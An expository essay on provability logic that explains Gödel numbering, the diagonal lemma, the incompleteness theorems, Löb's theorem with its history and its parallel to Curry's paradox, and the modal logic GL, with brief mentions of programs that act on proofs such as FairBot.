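# Self-reference and provability logic: the theorems they yield, and programs that act on proofs

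## How a formal theory can talk about its own proofs

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It goes back to Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a theory of whole-number arithmetic can express claims about which sentences it proves, and that some of these claims are in effect about themselves. In 1955 Martin Löb published the theorem that most later work relies on, and in the 1970s logicians turned the laws of provability into a modal logic, a calculus with one extra symbol for "it is provable that". Researchers later applied these results to the theory of belief, and then to computer programs that choose actions by searching for proofs, sometimes about their own source code.

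Self-reference does not by itself lead to contradiction, though it has a poor reputation, mostly because of the liar paradox. If "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. But "This sentence contains four words", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), also refers to itself and is simply false. Gödel's sentence, roughly "This sentence is not provable", has the same structure as the liar sentence, yet it leads to no contradiction and yields one of the best-known theorems of twentieth-century mathematics. Something about truth, as opposed to provability, makes the difference, and finding it requires knowing what a proof is and how a theory about numbers can also be about proofs.

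### Theories, proofs and code numbers

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the theorem. A computer can decide whether a list is a proof by checking it line by line, without understanding what the lines mean, and this is the fact that matters most for what follows.

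This section uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its language has a sign for zero, a sign S for "the successor of" (so SS0 is the number two), signs for addition and multiplication, and the usual logical vocabulary. Its basic axioms are that zero is not a successor, that different numbers have different successors, that x + 0 = x, and that x + Sy = S(x + y), along with two similar axioms for multiplication. PA also has an induction axiom for each property that a formula can express: if the property holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. The proof that one plus one is two derives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) from the second addition axiom and S0 + 0 = S0 from the first, and concludes that S0 + S0 = SS0.

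The notation ⊢ P means that PA proves P. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, complete if it proves every sentence of its language or that sentence's negation, and sound if it proves only true sentences. Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods, as a later example shows. We have good reason to think PA is sound, because its axioms are plain truths about numbers and its rules lead from truths only to truths.

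The language of PA refers only to numbers, so we use numbers to stand for sentences and proofs. Gödel introduced this method in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) for a larger system than PA, but it works for PA too. He gave each basic sign an odd number (0 has the number 1, S has 3, "not" has 5, and so on), then coded a string of signs as a single number by using the sign numbers as exponents of successive primes. The string S0 therefore has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and SS0 has the code 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1080. Because every number factors into primes in only one way, we can recover the string from its code. A proof is a list of strings, so we can code it by the same method.

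Once formulas and proofs have numbers, facts about proofs become facts about numbers. "This list is a proof of that formula" becomes an arithmetical relation between two codes, which is very complicated but of the same general kind as "x is a divisor of y". Richard Zach's *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’* recounts how Gödel built up to this relation through a chain of definitions, the forty-fifth of which is "x is a proof of y". The forty-sixth, "y is provable", puts "there is an x such that" in front of the forty-fifth.

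Write Prf(x, y) for the relation of proof to theorem, and ⌜P⌝ for the code number of P. Then

□P is the sentence ∃x Prf(x, ⌜P⌝),

that is, "some number encodes a PA proof of P". That small extra step in Gödel's list changes a good deal. For any particular number n, PA can settle whether n encodes a proof of P, because this is a finite check. If some n does encode one, then PA can exhibit it and so prove □P. But if P has no proof, then the numbers fail one after another without end, and no finite amount of failure amounts to a proof that they all fail.

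Most confusions about this subject come from mixing up □P and ⊢ P. □P is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove. It can be part of longer sentences of arithmetic, such as ¬□P, □P → P and □□P. ⊢ P is a statement in English, abbreviated with a symbol, that PA proves P. So ⊢ □P makes sense (PA proves that P has a proof), but □(⊢ P) does not, because ⊢ P is not a sentence of arithmetic. □P is true exactly when ⊢ P, but PA may be unable to prove ¬□P even when □P is false because P is unprovable.

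### Sentences that contain a description of themselves

The remaining ingredient is self-reference. The diagonal lemma states that for every property A(x) that a formula of PA can express, there is a sentence D such that

⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

In words, PA proves that D holds if and only if the code number of D has the property A.

The obvious way to write such a sentence fails. One would like to put D's own code number into D, but PA writes the number n as a 0 with n copies of S in front, and under the usual codings a formula that contains so long a string has a code larger than n. A sentence cannot contain its own code, just as a book can't contain a full copy of itself along with a preface. It can, however, contain a recipe from which the whole can be rebuilt, and programmers know this trick well. The following two lines of the language Python print exactly themselves:

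```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap, marked by %r. The second line fills the gap with a quotation of the template itself, and the result is the text of the whole program. The program could measure this text or search for a proof about it instead of printing it.

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* does the same with formulas. The self-application of a formula with one free variable is the result of replacing that variable with the formula's own code number. Let B(x) be the formula "the self-application of the formula with code x has property A", and let k be its code. Let D be B(k), the sentence "the self-application of the formula with code k has property A". The formula with code k is B(x), and its self-application is B(k), which is D. So D holds if and only if D has property A. Finding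 a formula's self-application from its code is a computation, and PA can prove the results of such computations, so this equivalence is also a theorem of PA.

Gödel anticipated the complaint that this is circular. He replied in a footnote that his sentence asserts only that one definite formula, picked out by a description, is unprovable, and that this formula then turns out, as if by accident, to be the sentence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the lemma's D and A(⌜D⌝) are different sentences, which PA proves to have the same truth value, and that nothing makes them the same in meaning. "A sentence that asserts its own unprovability" is therefore shorthand for this equivalence, which is enough for the theorems.

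### Three laws of provability

PA proves a good many things about □, but the arguments in this subject rarely need more than three of them. They are the derivability conditions, which Löb set out in his 1955 paper in place of a more cumbersome list from David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives, with □ for its provability predicate, they are:

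- D1. If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P.
- D2. ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3. ⊢ □P → □□P.

D1 means that if PA proves P, then PA also proves that P is provable. This holds because an actual proof of P has a specific code number n, and PA can verify by calculation that n encodes a proof of P.

D2 means that PA can prove that provability is closed under modus ponens, the step from P and P → Q to Q. A proof of P → Q, followed by a proof of P and then the line Q, is a proof of Q. Joining the proofs this way corresponds to a simple operation on their code numbers, and PA proves that the operation always gives the code of a proof of Q.

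D3 looks like D1 but is much harder to prove. D1 is a fact about PA, and D3 requires PA itself to prove that fact for any given P, that is, to prove that if P has a proof then so does □P. The reason to believe it is that the argument for D1 (take the proof, compute its code, verify the code step by step) uses only elementary reasoning about finite calculations, and induction makes PA strong enough to carry out that reasoning in general. The full proof is long and tedious, and most textbooks only sketch it.

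The list omits two tempting principles. The first is P → □P, "if P is true then P is provable". It differs from D1, which requires a proof of P and not just its truth. The second is □P → P, "if P is provable then P", which logicians call reflection for P. If PA is sound, every instance of reflection is true, but it does not follow that PA proves every instance.

### The liar and Tarski's theorem

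Suppose that PA had a formula T(x) that expressed truth. Whatever else one wants from such a formula, Alfred Tarski argued in the 1930s, it should yield

T(⌜P⌝) ↔ P

for every sentence P: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "not T". The result is a sentence λ with ⊢ λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), the liar in arithmetical dress. Tarski's condition, with λ in place of P, gives ⊢ T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ. Chaining the two equivalences gives ⊢ T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction.

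In English, it is unclear which assumption the liar paradox should make us give up. Here, the diagonal lemma is a theorem, so λ exists for any formula T, and the only assumption left to reject is that T satisfies Tarski's condition. If PA is consistent, no formula of PA satisfies it. Adding T as a new primitive symbol with all of Tarski's equivalences as axioms doesn't help, because the lemma also applies to the enlarged language, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent. PA therefore cannot express its own soundness in a single sentence, "everything PA proves is true", because no formula of PA defines truth. It can only express soundness as the separate sentences □P → P, one for each P.

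### The sentence that is not provable

Provability, unlike truth, does have a formula in PA. Apply the diagonal lemma to "not provable", and the result is a sentence G with

⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that PA proves neither G nor ¬G. The two halves need different assumptions.

If PA proves G, then by D1 it also proves □G. But PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so it also proves ¬□G and is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This half of the argument assumes only that PA is consistent.

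It follows that G is true, since G is equivalent to ¬□G, which means that no number encodes a proof of G, and none does. This is why people call G "true but unprovable", though the phrase can mislead, because "unprovable" here means unprovable in PA. If G is added to PA as an axiom, the new theory proves it in one line. But the new theory has its own provability formula, and hence a new Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. The same is true however many axioms are added, as long as they remain mechanically recognisable and the theory remains consistent.

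Now assume that ⊢ ¬G. Then ⊢ □G by the equivalence, so PA proves that a proof of G exists. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and PA has proved a false sentence. A sound theory proves nothing false, so if PA is sound, it does not prove ¬G. A weaker condition than soundness is enough, namely 1-consistency, which means that PA proves no false sentence of the simple form "there is a number with such and such a checkable property".

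Consistency alone is not enough for this argument about G. Consider the theory PA + ¬G, which adds the negation of G to PA as an axiom and is consistent because PA doesn't prove G. It proves □G, which says that some number encodes a PA proof of G, but it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not encode one. These theorems don't contradict each other, because no finite proof can combine all the separate refutations, but the theory is wrong about the numbers. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser avoided the difficulty by using a different sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code". Consistency is enough to show that PA proves neither this sentence nor its negation.

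Gödel seems to have reached the result differently. According to Zach, he was trying to prove the consistency of analysis relative to arithmetic, needed a definition of arithmetical truth, and discovered using something like the liar paradox that such a definition cannot be given in arithmetic. Since provability in arithmetic can be defined there, truth and provability are different properties of sentences, and if everything provable is true, some true sentence is not provable. This shorter argument assumes soundness, and one aim of the 1931 paper was to replace that assumption with a weaker, purely formal one.

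### Where the liar's argument stops

The liar paradox's reasoning fails at one step when "provable" replaces "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives a version of the original reasoning by reductio. If the liar sentence is true, then what it states is the case, so it is not true. This contradiction shows, without any remaining assumption, that the sentence is not true. But that is what the sentence states, so it is also true.

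Applied to G, the same argument starts by assuming □G and then has to pass from "G is provable" to G. That step is reflection for G, which is not among the derivability conditions, so the argument cannot continue. The derivability conditions do allow PA to get from □G to □⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. If PA could get from □G to ⊥ itself, PA would be inconsistent, but □⊥ is only the claim that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot simply refute. The result is that if PA is consistent, G has no proof.

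A truth predicate has to satisfy "P is true if and only if P" for every P, which lets one move freely between a sentence and the claim that it is true, whereas □ satisfies only D1, D2 and D3. The liar paradox depends on a step that these three conditions don't allow, so the same argument about provability yields a conditional theorem instead of a contradiction. Gödel remarked in another footnote that any paradox of this kind could be used for a similar proof of undecidability. If this explanation is right, other paradoxes about truth should turn into theorems about provability in the same way. The most important case is Löb's theorem, which comes from Curry's paradox ("if this sentence is true, then anything you like").

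The explanation can also be checked from the other side, by handing PA the missing licence and seeing whether the paradox returns. Suppose that a theory containing PA did prove □P → P for every P, with □ now standing for provability in that same theory and G for its Gödel sentence. Then:

1. ⊢ □G → G, by reflection.
2. ⊢ G → ¬□G, by the construction of G.
3. ⊢ ¬□G, since by lines 1 and 2 □G implies its own negation.
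4. ⊢ G, by line 3 and the construction of G.
5. ⊢ □G, by line 4 and D1, which contradicts line 3.

Reflection and D1 are enough to bring back the full paradox, without the converse principle P → □P. Richard Montague proved a closely related result in 1963 for knowledge in place of provability. He showed that a theory is inconsistent if it contains the principles that whatever one can know is true, that one can know this very principle, and that one can know the theorems of arithmetic and whatever follows from what one can know.

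We can still trust PA. If PA is sound, it stays sound when we add as new axioms all the sentences □P → P, where □ means provability in PA. The stronger theory proves G but doesn't prove that PA proves G, so line 5 fails. The argument works only when □ means provability in the whole theory, including its reflection axioms.

### Consistency, and a rule that accepts itself

A consistent theory, then, does not prove every instance of its own reflection principle. One unproved instance is □⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ replaces P. This is another way of writing ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥.

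The theorem gives no reason to doubt PA, because it limits only what PA itself can prove. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic in 1936, using methods that necessarily go beyond what PA can formalise. The theorem also depends on how one writes "provable". Rosser's trick uses a different formula, "P has a proof, and no number smaller than the code of that proof encodes a proof of not-P". If PA is consistent, this formula picks out exactly the same sentences as □, yet PA proves its own consistency when consistency is stated with Rosser's formula. Rosser's formula fails at least one of the derivability conditions. What PA can prove about provability therefore depends on those conditions, and not only on which sentences are provable.

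The second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent PA never proves ¬□P for any sentence P, even 0 = 1. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves ⊥ → P, and by D1 and D2 it proves □⊥ → □P. The contrapositive is ¬□P → ¬□⊥. So if PA proved that even one sentence had no proof, it would also prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do.

Reflection can also enter unnoticed through a program's rule for acting instead of an axiom. Suppose a program receives a sentence P, searches through all the proofs of PA in order, and accepts P as soon as it finds a proof that this very program accepts P. Although the program accepts nothing without a proof, the content of P plays no part in the search. Let a be the sentence "the program accepts P". The source code guarantees that a ↔ □a, and PA proves this. The equivalence alone is compatible with a program that accepts every sentence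 and with one that accepts none, much as "This sentence is true" can consistently be taken as true or false. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves a whatever P is, so the program will eventually accept any sentence it is given, including 0 = 1.

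## Löb's theorem, 1952 to 1955: the sentence that says it is provable

Gödel's sentence asserts its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Take a formal system adequate for arithmetic, and in it a formula with code number q "which expresses the proposition that the formula with Gödel number q is provable". Does the system prove this formula, or is the formula independent, neither provable nor refutable? For PA, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence H with

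⊢ H ↔ □H,

and Henkin's question becomes whether ⊢ H.

The reasoning about G doesn't carry over to H, because neither answer leads to an obvious problem. If PA proves H, then H is true, since H states that PA proves H. If PA doesn't prove H, then H is false and shouldn't be provable. Henkin left out the possibility that PA refutes H, and Halbach and Visser suggest why in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014). If PA proved ¬H, it would also prove ¬□H, but if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable.

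The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", has the same shape as H. We can consistently suppose that it is true or that it is false, and nothing determines which it is. PA has no formula for truth in general, but it does have formulas for truth among sentences of limited complexity, from which we can build truth-tellers inside arithmetic. Halbach (2021) explains in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* that PA may prove or refute such a truth-teller, depending on the coding, the truth formula and how one constructs the self-reference. This is not so surprising, because both 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 are provably equivalent to the claim that they themselves are true.

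Only the first of these examples works for provability. PA proves 0 = 0 ↔ □(0 = 0) because it proves both sides. To prove 0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1), it would have to prove ¬□(0 = 1), which states PA's own consistency. This was a hint in 1952 that Henkin's sentence might be better behaved than the truth-teller, though the first published answer suggested otherwise.

### Kreisel: it depends

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer to Henkin's question depends on which formula one uses to express provability. He counted a formula as expressing provability if, for every sentence, PA proves the formula applied to the sentence's code exactly when PA proves the sentence. He constructed two formulas that meet this condition and give opposite answers. Halbach and Visser present simpler examples that Henkin suggested.

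The first example uses the diagonal method to find a term t that denotes the code of the sentence "t = t, or the sentence with code t is provable". It then defines a new predicate, "x = t, or x is provable". The sentence with code t applies this predicate to its own code, so it asserts its own provability in the new sense, and PA proves it trivially because t = t. The new predicate still passes Kreisel's test, because the only sentence it could add to the provable ones is one that PA already proves.

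The second example gives the opposite result. Let u be the code of the sentence "u ≠ u, and the sentence with code u is provable", and let the new predicate be "x ≠ u, and x is provable". The sentence with code u again asserts its own provability in the new sense, but PA refutes it because u ≠ u is false. This predicate also passes the test, since it excludes only the sentence with code u, which PA doesn't prove if PA is consistent.

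In his 1954 review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "a is provable or is equal to q" is a different proposition from "a is provable", even if both are true of exactly the same numbers. He also pointed out that Kreisel's methods left the question open for the standard formula, which expresses that some number encodes a proof.

Kreisel's diagnosis was also incomplete. Halbach observes that applying the usual diagonal construction to the second predicate produces a provable sentence. This sentence and the refutable one both ascribe provability to themselves using the same predicate, so the answer depended on how Kreisel built the sentence as well as on the predicate. But some stranger predicates pass Kreisel's test and still yield sentences that are not provable, even with the usual construction. Visser found one whose sentence PA refutes, and Picollo found one whose sentence PA neither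 proves nor refutes.

### What Löb required of a provability formula

Martin Löb, of the University of Leeds, presented his solution at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in 1954. He published it the next year in a four-page paper, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955). Löb kept to the standard formula and listed five of its properties for his argument, though the proof requires only three, the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3.

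This approach avoids having to say what it means for a formula to express provability. Kreisel's answer was "it depends", so he needed both of his examples to be genuine provability formulas. Löb's answer was "yes, always", so he needed only that every genuine provability formula satisfies the three conditions. The proof still works if other formulas satisfy them too, such as x = x, which is true of every number and has nothing to do with proofs.

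Kreisel's first predicate also satisfies the derivability conditions. PA proves the sentence with code t, so by D1 it proves that this sentence is provable in the ordinary sense. PA can therefore prove that the extra clause "x = t" adds nothing to ordinary provability. His second predicate fails D2. Write □′ for it and χ for the sentence with code u. PA proves □′(0 = 0) and refutes □′χ, so if D2 held for □′, PA would prove ¬□′(0 = 0 → χ). Since □′ and □ differ only at χ, PA would then also prove ¬□(0 = 0 → χ), but if PA is consistent, it can't prove any sentence of that form.

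Kreisel later came to regard conditions like Löb's as a requirement on any sensible provability formula. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, speculates that Kreisel was reacting to what he saw as his own methodological blunder of 1953. Robinson's Q, a fragment of arithmetic that can't prove that addition is commutative, does not verify the conditions for the usual formula, so on Kreisel's view a sentence of Q can't express the consistency of Q. Visser rejects this argument. If the sentence expresses consistency when we read it as a statement about the natural numbers, he sees no reason why it should lose that meaning when we ask whether a weaker theory proves it. This seems right, and it fits Löb's use of his conditions as tools for a proof rather than as a definition of provability.

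### The proof, with Curry's paradox beside it

Löb's theorem is more general than an answer to Henkin:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

Henkin's sentence is a special case of Löb's theorem. PA proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H. Löb's first draft dealt only with this case, and a footnote in the published paper credits the referee with the general formulation. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

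The proof uses a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Proof of Löb's theorem*, explains the idea with "I am Santa Claus" as P. Suppose that ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then I am Santa Claus" is also provable, and so is "ψ is provable". Together these give a proof of "I am Santa Claus". Assuming that this sentence is true if it is provable, I am Santa Claus. We have shown that if ψ is provable, then I am Santa Claus. This is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ, and it follows that I am Santa Claus.

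Curry's paradox is the same argument with truth in place of provability. It starts from a sentence C equivalent to "if C is true, then P". In the table, T means "is true", TP is short for T(⌜P⌝), and "Tarski" refers to the condition that TQ ↔ Q for every sentence Q.

| Line | Löb's proof | Reason | Curry's argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | premise | TP → P | Tarski |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → P) | diagonal lemma | C ↔ (TC → P) | construction of C |
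| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | line 2, D1 | T(C → (TC → P)) | line 2, Tarski |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → P) | line 3, D2 | TC → T(TC → P) | line 3, Tarski |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | line 4, D2 | TC → (TTC → TP) | line 4, Tarski |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 | TC → TTC | Tarski |
| 7 | □ψ → □P | lines 5 and 6 | TC → TP | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □ψ → P | lines 7 and 1 | TC → P | lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | ψ | lines 8 and 2 | C | lines 8 and 2 |
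| 10 | □ψ | line 9, D1 | TC | line 9, Tarski |
| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

If line 1 is a theorem of PA, so is every other line in Löb's column. Lines 3 to 7 do not use line 1, so PA proves □ψ → □P for any P. The proof uses line 1 only at line 8, to get from □P to P.

The columns differ in the first line. In Curry's argument, one half of Tarski's condition supplies TP → P for every P, so the argument proves every sentence, including "I am Santa Claus". In Löb's proof, □P → P does not follow from the derivability conditions and needs its own proof. Without one, the argument stops at line 7, so it proves P only when □P → P is provable.

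Curry's argument also has a shortcut that Löb's lacks. Tarski's condition for C gives TC → C, and hence TC → (TC → P). Merging the two occurrences of TC gives line 8 without lines 3 to 7. The same shortcut in Löb's proof would require reflection for ψ, but the premise grants reflection only for P. Löb's proof uses D2 and D3 so that reflection for P is enough.

Haskell Curry published his paradox in 1942, in a form about properties rather than truth. Löb reached the truth version at the end of his paper when, again at the referee's suggestion, he applied his method of proof to the English sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* quotes Johan van Benthem on the odd contrast with Gödel, who had gone in the other direction, from a paradox about truth to a theorem about provability. Löb also noted that the paradox doesn't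 use the word "not", so anyone who hopes to avoid the liar paradox by changing the rules for negation must still deal with this one.

### Is the missing step really missing?

PA cannot in general prove reflection, the principle that if P is provable, then P is true. Sevilla Molina traces this to the meaning of □P, "there is a number that encodes a proof of P". The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, but they are also true of larger structures that contain additional, "nonstandard" numbers after all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, a nonstandard number may satisfy the formula for "encodes a proof of P" although no actual proof exists, so □P can be true there while P is false. Reflection still holds for the ordinary numbers, but PA can't prove it because its axioms are also true of structures in which it fails.

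Graham Priest, in *Inference* (2021), objects to the standard account of the two columns as too quick. People who block Curry's paradox by restricting Tarski's condition say that some of the condition's instances are not true. But every instance of □P → P is true if the axioms are sound, and it is true by the meaning of the word if "prove" means something like "establish". Priest argues that, since an axiom system for arithmetic is meant to capture the truths of arithmetic, we should expect one that proves all these instances. Löb's proof would then have to fail, either in merging repeated assumptions or in modus ponens. Priest points to existing systems that prove every truth of arithmetic, including every instance of □P → P, but also prove both G and its negation. In their logic, a contradiction does not imply everything, and modus ponens fails. Henkin's question, whether his sentence is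 provable, is still open for these systems.

Priest's argument is weakest where it reads "prove" as "establish". The box stands for proof from the axioms of PA, and we can establish things about PA by other means. Someone who trusts PA can add reflection for PA as new axioms and keep ordinary logic. Ordinary logic rules out only a consistent theory that proves reflection for its own provability. The systems Priest describes do prove reflection for their own provability, but they are inconsistent and give up modus ponens, which is a serious drawback.

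### The second incompleteness theorem, there and back

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is ⊥. Reflection for ⊥ is the consistency statement ¬□⊥, so if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves ⊥.

The table also contains Gödel's own route. With ⊥ in place of P, line 2 becomes ψ ↔ (□ψ → ⊥), which is equivalent to ψ ↔ ¬□ψ, so ψ is Gödel's sentence G. Line 7 becomes □G → □⊥. If PA also proves ¬□⊥, then it proves ¬□G, hence G, and hence □G by D1, so PA is inconsistent. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that a course can therefore prove Löb's theorem first and get the second incompleteness theorem as a corollary. Heck notes in *The Derivability Conditions* (2012) that Löb did not draw this corollary in his paper.

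Deriving Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem is more surprising than the reverse, because the incompleteness theorem looks like a single case of Löb's. The derivation applies the incompleteness theorem to PA + ¬P, which is PA with the negation of P as an extra axiom.

1. Suppose that ⊢ □P → P.
2. Then ⊢ ¬P → ¬□P, by contraposition.
3. So PA + ¬P proves ¬□P, "PA does not prove P".
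4. PA can show that if PA + ¬P is inconsistent, then PA proves P. This is ordinary proof by contradiction: if adding ¬P leads to an absurdity, P follows.
5. By lines 3 and 4, PA + ¬P proves that PA + ¬P is consistent.
6. By the second incompleteness theorem for PA + ¬P, that theory is inconsistent.
7. So PA proves P.

Line 4 is easy to overlook, and *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* goes straight from line 3 to line 6. Line 4 connects line 3, which is about provability in PA, to the second incompleteness theorem, which is about what a theory proves about its own provability. The argument isn't circular, because Gödel's proof of the second incompleteness theorem doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. Gödel's proof also works for PA + ¬P just as it does for PA.

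It is not clear who found this second derivation. In *Kreisel, Löb, and G2* (2012), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Aatu Koskensilta wrote that he had always associated it with Kreisel. Craig Smorynski (2012) recalled in reply that he had rediscovered the argument in about 1974 and that Dana Scott had told him it was Kreisel's, but that Kreisel denied ever having seen it. The earliest discovery Smorynski knew of was Saul Kripke's in 1967, and he took no position on whether someone had found it in the 1950s. Richard Heck (2012) added that George Boolos, who wrote a standard textbook on provability logic, had said that Kripke showed him the argument in 1966 at a restaurant in Harvard Square. Boolos said that this conversation did much to start his interest in the subject.

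### What PA cannot promise in advance

Löb's theorem limits PA's ability to prove that what it proves is true. If PA proves P, then it also proves □P → P, because an implication with a provable conclusion is provable. Löb's theorem gives the converse, that if PA proves □P → P, then it proves P. So PA proves □P → P, the reflection principle for P, exactly when it proves P, and the instances of reflection it proves yield no new theorems.

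Goldbach's conjecture, which we will call B, says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Before anyone looks for a PA proof of B, we might want a guarantee that if PA proves B, then B is true. A natural argument for this starts by supposing that B is false. Then some even number is a counterexample, and PA can check this by calculation, so PA proves ¬B. If PA also proves B, it is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent and proves B, then B is true.

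PA can carry out this whole argument. What it proves, however, is

¬□⊥ → (□B → B),

with the consistency of PA as an assumption, and it can't discharge that assumption if it is consistent. One might look for a cleverer argument that gets to □B → B without assuming consistency. Löb's theorem says that any such argument would already be enough to prove Goldbach's conjecture. PA can't have the guarantee more cheaply than the theorem it is supposed to guarantee.

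This limitation matters little in ordinary mathematics, because once someone has proved B in PA, no one needs a separate guarantee that B holds if it is provable. It matters to a reasoner that must decide in advance whether to rely on proofs it has not yet seen.

### Proving a sentence by showing that a proof would suffice

The theorem is also a method of proof. To prove P in PA, it is enough to prove in PA that if P has a proof, then P is true. One may therefore assume □P while arguing for P, which helps when P is itself partly about proofs.

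*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) mentions a sentence that asserts its own decidability, and it makes a good example. Let D be a sentence with

⊢ D ↔ (□D ∨ □¬D),

so that D says, in effect, "PA either proves me or refutes me". At first sight it is hard to tell whether it does. But suppose that D is provable. Then the right-hand side holds, and so D holds. This short argument uses only the equivalence, so PA proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem PA proves D. The sentence is decidable, as it asserts.

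The same method shows that its opposite, "PA neither proves nor refutes me", is false and that PA refutes it. Let U be equivalent to ¬□U ∧ ¬□¬U. If PA proves ¬U, then the second conjunct fails, so U is false. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □¬U → ¬U, and by Löb's theorem it proves ¬U.

Given a PA proof of □P → P, the eleven lines of the table, filled in with the details behind D1, D2 and D3, produce a PA proof of P, though neither argument writes that proof out directly. This construction makes Löb's theorem useful for programs that act when they find a proof, such as FairBot, which cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it.

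The truth of these sentences depends on more than their provability, and overlooking this is the "fallacy" in the 2023 paper's title. PA is sound, so any of these sentences that it proves are true. Adding the false axiom X, "PA is inconsistent", to PA gives an unsound theory. This theory proves X, and by D1 it also proves that X is provable in it, so it proves that X is equivalent to its own provability. X therefore counts as a sentence that asserts its own provability, and it is provable but false.

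### Why the theorem doesn't prove everything

Löb's theorem applies to a sentence P only if PA itself proves □P → P. A common misreading requires only that □P → P be true. On that reading, since whatever PA proves is true, □P → P holds for every P, and PA would therefore prove every P. Reasoning outside PA, we may be confident that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. But that confidence rests on the soundness of PA, which PA can't even state in a single sentence.

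A subtler version appears as a puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. The deduction theorem of ordinary logic states that if F follows from the assumption H, then H → F is provable outright. Löb's theorem seems to show that P follows from □P → P. Together they seem to give

⊢ (□P → P) → P

for every P. With ⊥ for P, this formula simplifies to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory can't do.

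The table shows where the reasoning fails if we only assume □P → P, by adding it to PA as an axiom. Lines 2 to 7 are still theorems of PA. Lines 8 and 9 use the new axiom, so at line 9 the enlarged theory proves ψ, but PA might not. Line 10 then needs D1 to pass from ψ to □ψ, but □ψ means that PA proves ψ, which we haven't shown. Reinterpreting the box as provability in the enlarged theory doesn't help, because the new axiom is about proofs in PA and would no longer supply line 1.

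The deduction theorem is about what follows from an assumption, and Löb's theorem is about what PA proves once it has proved the premise. To put Löb's theorem inside PA, one must therefore record that the premise is provable, and claim only that the conclusion is provable too:

⊢ □(□P → P) → □P.

PA does prove this, for every P.

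## Gödel–Löb logic in the 1970s: calculating what self-referential sentences say

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formula □(□P → P) → □P first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 article by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics. In the early 1970s, logicians in several countries independently made it the main axiom of a logic of provability, now called GL after Gödel and Löb. Gödel and Löb had each needed a special argument for one kind of self-referential sentence, but with GL one can work out what such a sentence amounts to by filling in a short table of truth values.

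### The axioms and what they leave out

The formulas of GL contain variables p, q, r and so on, the constant ⊥, the usual connectives and the box. GL has three kinds of axiom:

- Every tautology of propositional logic, including those with boxed formulas in place of variables.
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.
- □(□A → A) → □A. If reflection for A is provable, so is A.

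GL has two rules, modus ponens and necessitation. Necessitation allows the step from A to □A only when A is a theorem of GL, and the formula A → □A is not itself a theorem.

The condition D3, □A → □□A, is not on the list because GL can derive it. Let B be A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, the assumptions A and □B together imply B, so A → (□B → B) is a theorem. Necessitation and the second axiom turn this into □A → □(□B → B), and Löb's axiom then gives □A → □B. B also implies □A, so □B implies □□A, and □A → □□A follows. In arithmetic, D3 must still be proved separately, because the proof that PA satisfies Löb's axiom uses it.

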